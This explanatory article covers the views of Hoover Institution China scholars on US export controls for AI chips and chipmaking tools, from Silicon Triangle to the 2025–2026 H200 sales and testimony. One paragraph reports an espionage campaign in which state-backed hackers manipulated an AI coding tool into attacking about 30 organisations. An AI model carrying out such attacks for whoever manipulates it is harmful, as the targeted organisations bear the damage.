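# Hoover Institution China scholars on AI chip export controls and US technology policy toward China

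## Who speaks on China and technology at the Hoover Institution?

The Hoover Institution is a public policy research centre at Stanford University. Several of its scholars debate how much advanced technology the United States should let China buy. The debate is mostly about AI chips, the processors that companies use in large numbers to train and run AI models, and the machines that make those chips. Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls, rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them, to keep the most capable chips and machines out of China. The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), describes two camps. One wants to lift controls on advanced chips so that American firms stay competitive and Chinese customers stay dependent on them. The other argues that looser rules would fill gaps in China's own chip production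 and give away an American advantage.

The Hoover Institution takes no side as an institution. It states on its China program's page that the opinions there belong to their authors and do not necessarily reflect those of Hoover or Stanford. It therefore helps to know who holds a given "Hoover view" on chips and who else employs that person.

### The program and its chairs

Hoover's hub for China research is its program on the US, China, and the World (USCW), which opened on 1 October 2024, according to the Hoover Institution's review of that year's work. The program took over an earlier project called China's Global Sharp Power ("sharp power" means foreign influence through pressure and manipulation). USCW aims to understand the politics and economics inside China that shape Beijing's capabilities and intentions; to improve US policymaking on technology, economics and national security, which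 includes chip policy; and to work out strategies with partner countries for the problems China poses elsewhere.

The USCW program's research page lists *China's Influence & American Interests* (2018), the semiconductor report *Silicon Triangle* (2023) and *The Boiling Moat* (2024), a book on defending Taiwan. All three came out before the program existed, so readers can be unsure who wrote them. The program has two co-chairs and a small staff, and some of Hoover's best-known voices on chips are not among them.

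Elizabeth Economy, one of the co-chairs, is a political scientist who ran Asia studies at the Council on Foreign Relations for more than a decade. From 2021 to 2023 she took leave from Hoover to serve as senior adviser for China in the Department of Commerce. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, issued the October 2022 chip controls while she was there. This overlap is not evidence that she helped draft them, and her official biography, the Hoover Institution's *Elizabeth Economy*, mentions no such role. It says she "regularly consults for US government agencies and companies" but does not name them. She also sits on the boards of two non-profits, the National Endowment for Democracy and the National Committee on US-China Relations.

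Her co-chair, Glenn Tiffert, is a historian of modern China. He leads Stanford's part in SECURE, a $67 million National Science Foundation program to protect American research from foreign interference. He therefore runs federally funded work on a problem about which he also gives policy advice, which is a different kind of outside interest from a company post.

### Fellows with other employers

Matt Pottinger, Tarun Chhabra and Matthew Turpin all hold visiting appointments at Hoover, worked on China or technology policy in the White House, and have other jobs.

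Pottinger reported from China for Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal*, then fought in Iraq and Afghanistan. He spent four years on the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, first as senior director for Asia and then, from 2019 to 2021, as deputy national security adviser. The Yorktown Institute's *Matt Pottinger* credits him with leading the first Trump administration's work on its shift in China policy. He now chairs the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and is a senior fellow at Yorktown and a distinguished visiting fellow at Hoover. He is also chief executive of Garnaut Global, which the 21st Century China Center's *Matt Pottinger* describes as a China research firm serving asset managers and corporate clients. On the disclosure form for his February 2023 testimony in Congress (U.S.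 House of Representatives, 2023), he listed Garnaut Global as an organisation that had an interest in the subject of the hearing and in which he held a fiduciary role. Such a firm probably gains business when investors worry about China, though it is hard to say whether tighter or looser chip rules would benefit it more.

Of the people in this account, Chhabra has the clearest documented role in the Biden-era export controls. He worked at the NSC from 2021 to 2025, later as deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security. The Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* states that he led the development of US policy on export controls and on inbound and outbound investment. He is now head of national security policy at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, and a distinguished visiting fellow at Hoover.

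Which of those two posts comes first depends on who introduces him. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (2026) has Hoover in the title and Anthropic in the first sentence. When he appeared before a Senate foreign relations subcommittee, the Hoover Institution announced the testimony of a "Hoover Institution fellow", while the Washington Examiner's headline was *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. He wrote his prepared text in the first person plural, stating that "we believe" the Biden administration had not acted decisively or fast enough to extend the American lead. He was faulting an administration whose chip policy he had helped to run and, as a company executive, asking for measures that would hold back his employer's Chinese competitors. Few people know the controls better, but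 he is an interested party, and a listener who heard only his Hoover title would not know that.

Turpin served in the US Army for more than 22 years. In 2018 and 2019 he was the NSC's director for China and the Commerce Secretary's senior adviser on China, and he managed work across government agencies to develop and carry out China policy. He left government before the October 2022 rule. The 21st Century China Center's *Matt Turpin* lists him as senior counselor at Palantir Technologies, a data-analysis company whose customers include the US military; ITIF's *Matthew Turpin* and a Hoover Institution interview list him as senior adviser.

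Larry Diamond, a political scientist who studies democracy, approaches the subject through his work on Chinese influence abroad. He and Orville Schell of the Asia Society, a non-profit organisation based in New York, edited *China's Influence & American Interests: Promoting Constructive Vigilance*.

Hoover and the Asia Society also ran a joint working group on semiconductors, which produced the report *Silicon Triangle*. Turpin contributed to the report. Its recommendations are the working group's, not those of USCW, which Hoover founded more than a year later.

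### How a chip export control works

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the president regulate exports and directs the Commerce Department to carry out most of that regulation, as the Government Accountability Office explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The bureau (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled type of good, software or know-how a code. An exporter finds the code for its product and checks whether a sale to the intended country needs a licence. If it does, BIS considers the destination, the buyer and the use before deciding whether to grant one. For some sales BIS starts from a "presumption of denial", but it can still approve applications case by case, so an administration can loosen a control without repealing anything.

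A list of products is only one of the tools. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sets out three more:

- Controls on the buyer work through the Entity List, a BIS register of foreign organisations to which firms may sell controlled US goods only with a licence.
- Controls on the use can cover otherwise unrestricted goods. A spare part may need a licence if it is going to a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips.
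- Controls on services apply to people. Since October 2022 an American who supports advanced chip production in China has needed a licence, even where no controlled American product is involved.

US export controls would leave a large gap if they stopped at the border, since factories in Taiwan and South Korea make many of the chips and Dutch and Japanese firms make much of the equipment. The Foreign Direct Product Rule fills part of that gap by extending US controls to foreign-made products that are the direct product of American technology or software, or that are made on equipment that is. In 2020 BIS applied the rule to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, so foreign factories that used American tools came under US controls when they made chips for Huawei. No US ally has a real equivalent, according to CSIS, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography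 machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Washington can claim authority over much foreign production, but it still needs allied governments to act.

Enforcement is the weak part of the export controls. The Entity List covers named organisations, and companies can avoid it by restructuring. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS never listed Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers. Exporters' liability depends largely on what they know about the final use of their goods, and BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China. Penalties can be large, but they come late. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 and paid about $213 million for sales to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021.

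### The rules from October 2022 to January 2025

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, the software and machines needed to design and make them, and components for building those machines. The rules did not cover older "legacy" chips, such as those used in cars and appliances. An AI chip was restricted if it exceeded limits on both total processing performance, a score for raw calculating power, and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China with data links slow enough to comply. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s. After its release, the Nasdaq stock index fell 3.1 percent in a day.

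In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test, extended the controls to chips with processing performance scores as low as 1,600, down from 4,800, and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area. As CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reconstructs the reasoning, a buyer could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The update covered the A800 and H800. It also extended licence requirements to 43 more countries, because Chinese firms could obtain chips through subsidiaries and partners abroad. Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20, which was later the subject of a long dispute in Washington.

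By **December 2024**, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had produced a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone, a chip well beyond what the 2022 rule was meant to allow. SMIC used older lithography machines and printed each layer in several passes. That month BIS responded with controls on tools suited to that technique, and it extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to chipmaking equipment built abroad, even if the only American content was a single chip. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit close to the processor and feed it data. Without fast memory, an AI processor sits idle much of the time, and only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominated the supply.

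One loophole from that round involved an overhead track that carried silicon wafers between SMIC's advanced factory, which the controls covered, and its legacy factory, which they did not. BIS told exporters to treat such a physical connection as a warning sign.

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued two rules. One required chip factories to do more checks. Huawei had used other design firms as go-betweens to obtain AI chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, so factories now had to presume that any advanced chip from an unapproved designer was restricted.

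The other was the AI diffusion rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system. The United States and 18 partner countries could buy advanced chips freely. Most other countries faced licences and a ceiling on total computing power, with easier terms for approved data centres. China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule also introduced the first controls on the weights (the numerical parameters set during training) of the most advanced closed AI models.

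On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The GAO found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, because Commerce had taken none of the formal steps to repeal it. It also found that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule under the law that requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress. Many accounts since the announcement, including the Congressional Research Service's, nevertheless treat the diffusion rule as rescinded.

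The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not repeal the diffusion rule until 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), reports that BIS then removed most of the rule, including its controls on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced chips. The same measure requires licences for chips going to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The BIS announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the NSC with the drafting. Whether someone held a post at Commerce is therefore a poor guide to whether they shaped a given control.

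## What did Hoover's 2023 semiconductor report want export controls to do?

In July 2023, nine months after the October 2022 rule, the joint working group of Hoover and the Asia Society published its report on semiconductors, *Silicon Triangle*. Diamond, Schell and James O. Ellis Jr., a retired admiral, edited the report, which has nine chapters by different authors and a conclusion. Much of it concerns chip production in the United States and cooperation with Taiwan, with proposals on tax breaks, permits, stockpiles and visas for engineers. Export controls come up mainly in the last group of recommendations, on China, and the working group's members did not all agree about them.

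The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations* presents the editors' final judgments, giving the most weight to ideas with broad support and labelling others as the view of a majority or of "some" members. Every member accepted some use of controls to protect technology developed in the United States. Some wanted robust controls on critical emerging technologies. Others would use them sparingly, on technology that is directly relevant to security or that China would find hard to copy. They reasoned that if China can copy a product, controlling its export only makes American firms lose market share.

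### Sell the chips, control the tools

Pottinger, in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, argued for robust export controls under a policy he called "constrainment". He compared chips to oil and said the United States should let the oil flow to China but stop China from becoming OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters. He worried that China would make so many of the world's chips that it could withhold them from democracies. He quoted a 2020 address in which Xi Jinping called for making foreign supply chains more dependent on China to deter others from cutting off its supplies. Xi presented this as defence, but Pottinger answered that Beijing had already restricted trade with Australia, Norway, South Korea and others to force changes in their policies.

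Because of this aim, he cared more about chipmaking machines than about finished chips. A Chinese company that buys the machines can make its own chips for years instead of having to keep buying foreign ones. The chapter's introduction calls the approach a "jet-engine strategy", which restricts tools and subsystems rather than the final product. Subsystems are the parts inside a chipmaking machine, such as power supplies, vacuum systems and the electrostatic chucks that hold a silicon wafer in place.

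Pottinger's main example was NAURA, China's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, with sales of $1.2 billion in 2021. Its machines coat wafers with thin films, etch them and clean them. NAURA bought subsystems from American companies such as MKS Instruments and Advanced Energy, from Comet in Europe, and from Kyocera, Sumitomo and others in Japan. Pottinger did not accuse these suppliers of wrongdoing. He wrote that each sale made commercial sense to the seller, but that the buyers worked under a state policy of absorbing foreign technology and then displacing the firms that supplied it. The October 2022 rule already covered some American components but did little about Japanese and European firms that sold parts directly to Chinese toolmakers. According to the conclusion, Chinese companies reacted by buying equipment piecemeal and trying to assemble it themselves.

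He conceded that controls "tend to delay, rather than deny" an adversary's access to technology, and that his strategy could cost American and allied firms a good deal and even slow the industry's progress worldwide. He thought delay was worth these drawbacks because the Biden administration had decided to keep as large a lead as possible, whereas earlier policy had aimed only to stay a couple of generations ahead. He also hoped that continued dependence would make Xi less confident that China could withstand a war over Taiwan, though he thought chips were unlikely to decide the matter.

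None of this works if other countries fill the orders. Pottinger therefore proposed reviving COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. He listed eight steps for Washington:

1. Raise the talks on chip controls with Japan and the Netherlands to the level of national security advisers, and form a larger group on supply chains.
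2. Ban exports of equipment for making logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) between 16 and 28 nanometres, and consider tariffs to keep allied firms in that business.
3. Persuade the Dutch to restrict ASML's deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print such chips, if only by moving Chinese customers to the back of the queue.
4. Extend the Foreign Direct Product Rule blacklist to the subsidiaries and affiliates of listed companies, and add China's machine tool firms.
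5. Help move related production, such as circuit boards and packaging, to Southeast Asia, India and Mexico.
6. Widen the ban on government purchases of goods containing certain Chinese chips to cover services and critical infrastructure.
7. Encourage Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers to shift production out of China, and align both governments with the Foreign Direct Product Rule.
8. Judge the European Union's seriousness by whether it joins in controls or trade measures.

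### Why Chinese subsidies had disappointed

Tiffert's chapter, *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, describes how badly China's chip programme had gone. The Made in China 2025 plan set a target of 40 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2020, but Tiffert cited an industry estimate that Chinese-owned firms reached 5.9 percent. They fell short despite heavy state subsidies, which between 2014 and 2018 came to 40 percent of revenue at China's SMIC, compared with about 3 percent at TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

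He gave four reasons. China lacked skilled people, and fewer than 14 percent of its 2020 graduates in relevant subjects entered the industry. Local governments gave their incentives to foreign companies with proven technology, so much of the new output belonged to Intel, Samsung and TSMC. Fraud was common. A project in Wuhan billed as an $18.5 billion investment collapsed without finishing a building, and one of its founders had only an elementary education and used a false identity. Politically connected families also steered capital to their own networks.

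Export controls also have a drawback in Tiffert's account, because they create demand for Chinese equipment and software. As long as Chinese firms could buy the world's best machines and design software, they had little reason to buy inferior Chinese products, and investors had little reason to fund Chinese suppliers. US controls took that choice away. Tiffert expected the controls to be "devastating" for China's industry in the short to medium term, but he also wrote that they "hand much of the market back to indigenous suppliers", and that Beijing was reportedly preparing to subsidise the switch.

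The Hoover Institution's summary of an interview with Tiffert includes a warning that US controls could unintentionally help China become self-sufficient. Tiffert is more guarded in the transcript. He said China had already pursued self-sufficiency for 25 to 30 years, so controls would perhaps intensify an effort that had brought "diminishing results". He thought China was very unlikely to reach its goals in advanced chips if the allies cooperated.

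This makes Pottinger's interest in subsystems easier to understand. If a ban on foreign machines sends Chinese factories to NAURA, limiting what foreign suppliers can sell to NAURA could keep it from filling the gap. But those limits could also help Chinese makers of power supplies and vacuum parts, by giving them customers who have no other source. Pottinger did not explain where that process would stop.

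### The dispute over legacy chips

Tiffert expected China to respond to the controls by investing in older chips, which it could already make. The chapter by Turpin and Robert Daly, *Mitigating the Impact of China's Nonmarket Behavior in Semiconductors*, addresses that possibility, and Turpin explained its argument in an August 2023 interview with the Hoover Institution. Chip companies spend heavily to develop each new generation and depend on sales of older chips to pay for the next one. If subsidised Chinese factories flood the market, their competitors lose that income and some leave the business. Buyers then depend on China for essential parts, including those for military equipment such as destroyers built in the early 2000s, which use older chips.

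Pottinger agreed about the danger, but his remedy was to deny China the equipment for 28-nanometre chips. Turpin thought export controls in this range "would make no sense", because China already had the tools and the know-how. He preferred anti-dumping duties and tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which lets the government act against unfair foreign practices. But he complained that anti-dumping law generally requires companies to show harm first, by which time they have lost workers and customers. He and Daly wanted Washington to act before that.

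Pottinger answered the objection that China already had the machines by saying that "scale matters". A factory can keep running the equipment it owns, but it needs new machines to expand, and he feared that expansion. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, written after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, reported that Japan's restrictions on chipmaking tools were expected to impede new Chinese capacity at 28 nanometres as well as at more advanced levels. This gives some support to Pottinger's view that equipment controls can slow growth in older chips, but it does not show that the gain is worth the lost sales.

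A majority of the working group thought that the United States and its allies should err towards stronger action against China's plans for self-sufficiency and exports. Only "some" members backed the 28-nanometre equipment ban, which the editors called controversial. Members also disagreed about whether the ban would damage Western toolmakers' research budgets, and whether the case for it was really about security or about protecting industry. On the latter, the editors answered that "what is economic today could become security tomorrow". This is a weak test, since it would justify controls on almost any product. Kharis Templeman, the Hoover research fellow who interviewed Turpin, doubted that the report as a whole had a concrete answer on legacy chips.

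### What the conclusion recommended

The editors recorded no dissent from several other recommendations. The United States and its partners would keep selling ordinary chips to China but prohibit sales of advanced ones. Congress would give BIS more money and staff, and the bureau would replace its outdated databases. Pottinger's chapter quoted CSIS's finding that searching them twice for the same thing might return different records.

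They also wanted BIS to abandon what they called the flawed "end use" paradigm for China, in which a buyer states what it will do with a product and officials try to confirm it. BIS reportedly had only two officers in China at times to carry out these checks. Pottinger argued that more officers would not solve the problem. Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion lets it require any company to serve the armed forces, secretly if necessary, so a buyer that states its plans truthfully may still become a military supplier later. The editors recommended that officials presume that any sensitive technology that can be diverted to an unwanted use will be. Turpin made a similar point about the years before October 2022, when Washington restricted named users and China could set up a new front company almost at once to get around this.

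The editors adopted Pottinger's proposal to extend the blacklist to affiliates, and added China's makers of chipmaking equipment. Some members wanted to go further and apply the strictest form of the rule to every Chinese company on the Entity List. The editors left this as a possible later step because it would hurt businesses in allied countries. The passages on BIS and the blacklist follow Pottinger's chapter closely, in places almost word for word, so they show that the editors accepted his arguments but are not independent evidence for those arguments.

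Members broadly wanted allies to coordinate better but disagreed about how. Some proposed a small, discreet group modelled on COCOM, in which governments would agree on a goal, such as limiting China's production of chips below 16 nanometres, and each would choose how to meet it. Others proposed a larger body to replace the Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's looser successor, whose members include Russia, which can block decisions. The new body would include Israel and Taiwan, which belonged to neither COCOM nor Wassenaar.

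### Objections from the Cold War and from the chip industry

Pottinger concluded from COCOM's record that it worked when the United States led it well. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, draws a much less encouraging lesson from the same record.

COCOM's lists grew because almost any advanced technology has some military use and politicians feared looking soft. Longer lists were harder to enforce and annoyed the allies. Toshiba, the Japanese manufacturer, refused to sell the Soviets milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling them similar ones. Soviet shipyards then used Toshiba's machines to make quieter submarine propellers. Theft also weakened the controls. A CIA official said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

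The article attributes the Soviet lag mainly to an economy that could not absorb what it acquired. China's economy can absorb what it acquires, and China trades far more with America's allies than the Soviet Union did. The article also finds the same growth in today's controls and quotes a former Biden official who said, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard", meaning the range of technologies under control.

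This evidence is consistent with Pottinger's claim about delay. The article cites a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that controls contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics, and it accepts that they probably mattered. Its argument is strongest against the 28-nanometre ban. Allies have agreed to controls on a few advanced machines with obvious military relevance, but banning equipment for chips in cars and refrigerators would mean giving up much more trade to address a less obvious danger. Pottinger's best answer is that a handful of companies, most of them in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, make the critical equipment, so there are fewer sellers to watch than under COCOM.

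The commercial objection is that slowing China also costs American companies money. CSIS found that the early controls hurt Chinese chipmakers. The memory maker YMTC was reportedly laying off a tenth of its staff, and SMIC warned of delays at a new plant. But American equipment companies were losing revenue that funds their research, and Beijing was encouraging Chinese firms to design products without American chips. Chinese companies also stockpiled Dutch and Japanese machines in the months before those countries' controls took full effect. CSIS called the idea that the United States and its allies can significantly slow China's progress "a hypothesis—nothing more".

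The working group answered some of these objections by noting that Western toolmakers were profitable before the surge in Chinese orders, and that factories elsewhere were waiting years for ASML machines. But those waiting orders could replace lost Chinese sales only until they were filled, and the editors admitted that a 28-nanometre ban would probably cost Western firms more than the existing restrictions did. The stockpiling supports another of Pottinger's arguments, that Washington should bring in Japan and the Netherlands before it announces a rule.

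### How the proposals compare with later policy

Several later measures resemble what the working group asked for. The closest came in December 2024, when BIS put Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List and, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts, added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to its controls.

The working group's proposal on affiliates became a rule that BIS published on 30 September 2025. The rule extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It was broader than the proposal, which concerned only the Foreign Direct Product Rule blacklist. The rule then became a bargaining chip, and BIS suspended it that November for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027, so in late 2026 a listed company's unlisted subsidiary could still escape the restrictions on its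 parent.

DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) ties the extension to the trade truce between the two governments. China likewise extended the suspension of its export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). *Silicon Triangle* had called for a "sliding scale" of measures that Washington could tighten or relax as China's behaviour changed. A suspension fits that idea but fits poorly with constrainment, because a policy of slowing an industry over many years is less effective if each round of trade talks can suspend it.

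There is no new COCOM, and Washington has relied on separate arrangements with a few governments. CSIS described the allied response in 2023 as piecemeal, with neither Japan nor the Netherlands naming China as a country of concern. In 2025 the Trump administration negotiated with both governments about stopping staff of ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron from servicing machines in Chinese factories. The working group had suggested that the Dutch might decline new maintenance contracts.

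Policy on legacy chips has moved slowly towards Turpin's remedy. The US Trade Representative opened a Section 301 investigation into Chinese legacy chips in December 2024. A year later it found grounds for tariffs but set the initial rate at zero, with an increase due in June 2027. Kilcrease and Gertz of the Center for a New American Security submitted comments on a separate Section 301 investigation, which covers excess industrial capacity in general. They urged the Trade Representative to consider acting even where China's growing market share does not come from excess capacity.

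BIS still uses end-use controls, and its November 2026 rule on data centres abroad created a new one. But the same rule also made it harder for chip factories to rebut the January 2025 presumption against unapproved chip designers, as Morrison Foerster explains. That change is closer to the editors' advice to assume the worst.

These resemblances are poor evidence that the report had any effect. Japan and the Netherlands were already tightening their equipment controls when it came out, and the Treasury Department had for years applied a similar 50 percent ownership test to companies under sanctions, so BIS had a more readily available model than Pottinger's chapter. In June 2025 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Sarah Stewart (2025) did cite *Silicon Triangle* as a source for the fact that older chips support many advanced American weapons. She attributed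 the statement to "the Hoover Institution", although it comes from the working group's passage on the 28-nanometre equipment ban, a proposal that only some of the group's members supported.

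## Should the United States sell advanced AI chips to China?

In 2023, *Silicon Triangle* recommended that the United States keep selling ordinary chips to China but ban sales of advanced ones. The Trump administration has since changed the cutoff between the two more than once. Chhabra and Pottinger have both urged Congress not to let China buy chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200.

### From the H20 to the H200

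In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China after the October 2023 rules. The H20's fast memory makes it useful for running trained AI models on a large scale. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy*. The administration let sales resume in July. In December, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, but not the newer Blackwell chips.

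On 13 January 2026, BIS released a rule that let officials consider each application to sell H200 chips individually, subject to security conditions. The arrangement routed the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff before they went on to China. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

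Beijing then became the bigger obstacle. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) added that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped shipping them, but did not say why.

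Congress has meanwhile come close to writing its own rules. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got an earlier chip bill, the Gain AI Act, removed from the annual defence bill. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks put a new one into the Senate's version of the next defence bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two related bills to the final package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress had not yet released the final text. The three bills would work as follows:

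- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers Chinese companies that use such chips remotely.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

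### Chhabra's case for withholding computing power

Chhabra testified to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025, shortly before Trump approved H200 sales to China. He spoke for Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) argued that building the best AI models takes energy, talent and compute, meaning the total computing power available. China does well on the first two. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure, and it trains its own researchers in large numbers. It lags meaningfully only on compute, which Washington can withhold. He therefore called chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

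He asked the administration to block sales of both Blackwell and H200 chips to China. His reasons were partly commercial. He argued that American chips would keep Chinese AI companies supplied until Chinese chipmakers could replace them, and that subsidised Chinese firms would then push American ones out of other markets, as he thought had happened with 5G telecoms equipment. He also wanted tighter equipment controls, and voluntary standards with allies under which AI developers would test their models for dangers and publish the results.

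A ban on shipping chips does not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power in another country or using an American model over the internet. Chhabra wanted both loopholes closed. The BIS rule of November 2026 addresses renting. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence once a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of computing power on the bureau's performance score. That equals 2,500 chips scoring 4,800 points each, the limit BIS set in 2022. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

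The second loophole is closer to Anthropic's own business. In September 2025 the company stopped serving majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world, and Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to consider industry-wide restrictions. He said Anthropic had put national security ahead of near-term profit. The proposal may still be right, but Anthropic has more than one commercial reason to want it. If it was the only leading American developer with such a policy, as Chhabra believed, a general rule would also stop its American rivals from taking the customers it had turned away.

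To show the danger, Chhabra described an espionage campaign that Anthropic had detected that September. Chinese state-sponsored hackers manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations, and the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Because the hackers used an American model, the episode supports limiting access to models much more than limiting chip sales.

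### Pottinger's three "myths"

Pottinger appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026, the day after BIS released the H200 rule. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), he compared the sales to giving China the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. He blamed the decision on three "myths".

The first was that China had nearly caught up in chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said in November 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI". Pottinger replied that Beijing's spending suggested otherwise, since it had just set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. He also quoted Chinese AI scientists who had spoken at a conference four days earlier. Because of the shortage of compute, Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave at most a 20 percent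 chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said the gap might be widening. These statements are good evidence because company scientists would normally talk up their own prospects, but a developer who wants Beijing to allow Nvidia imports also has a reason to stress the shortage.

The second myth was that China would become "addicted" to American chips and give up making its own. Pottinger quoted Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said "the purpose of importing [technology] is to catch up better". Beijing's limits on H200 imports later in the year support Pottinger's argument.

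Pottinger answered the third, that America had already lost, with his recommendations. He argued that Washington should let China spend hundreds of billions of dollars trying to reinvent American technology. Congress should reverse the H200 decision, write lasting limits into law and close the loopholes through which China makes, buys or rents computing power. Japan and the Netherlands should stop selling and servicing equipment that American companies are not allowed to sell or service. He called the conditions that Commerce officials were attaching to chip exports "a valiant effort, but not nearly enough", which is consistent with his earlier argument against end-use checks.

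In 2026 he put finished chips first and chipmaking tools last, reversing his order from 2023. This is partly because of timing. When *Silicon Triangle* came out in 2023, the ban on the best AI chips was in force and he was looking for what it had missed. By January 2026, the ban itself was loosening.

But Pottinger's aim seems to have changed too. Constrainment was meant to keep China dependent on foreign chips, and supporters of H200 sales say they want much the same thing. Pottinger now says that Beijing will never accept such dependence. If he is right, selling chips cannot create it, but controls may not preserve it for long either. He could reply that equipment controls keep China dependent, and he did still ask for those. But he also tells Beijing to "be our guest" in spending its money on home-made chips, which suggests he is less worried about China's share of the chip market than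 about who leads in AI.

### How large is the gap in computing power?

Chhabra told the senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that production of American designs was probably about a hundred times larger. Multiplying the two gives roughly 400 times as much new computing power. His figures are based on June 2025 testimony by Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, so they are the government's rather than Anthropic's.

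The ratio of 400 compares chips by where they were designed, not by which country can use them. Suppose China's own chips provide 1 unit of computing power a year and American designs provide 400. If Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent 1 percent of the American total, they gain 4 units and have 5 altogether. Everyone else has 396, so the ratio drops to about 79. On Chhabra's numbers, a small leak would add more computing power than Huawei's production does, which is a strong argument for watching smugglers and overseas data centres. The calculation leaves out chips installed in earlier years, software quality and electricity supply.

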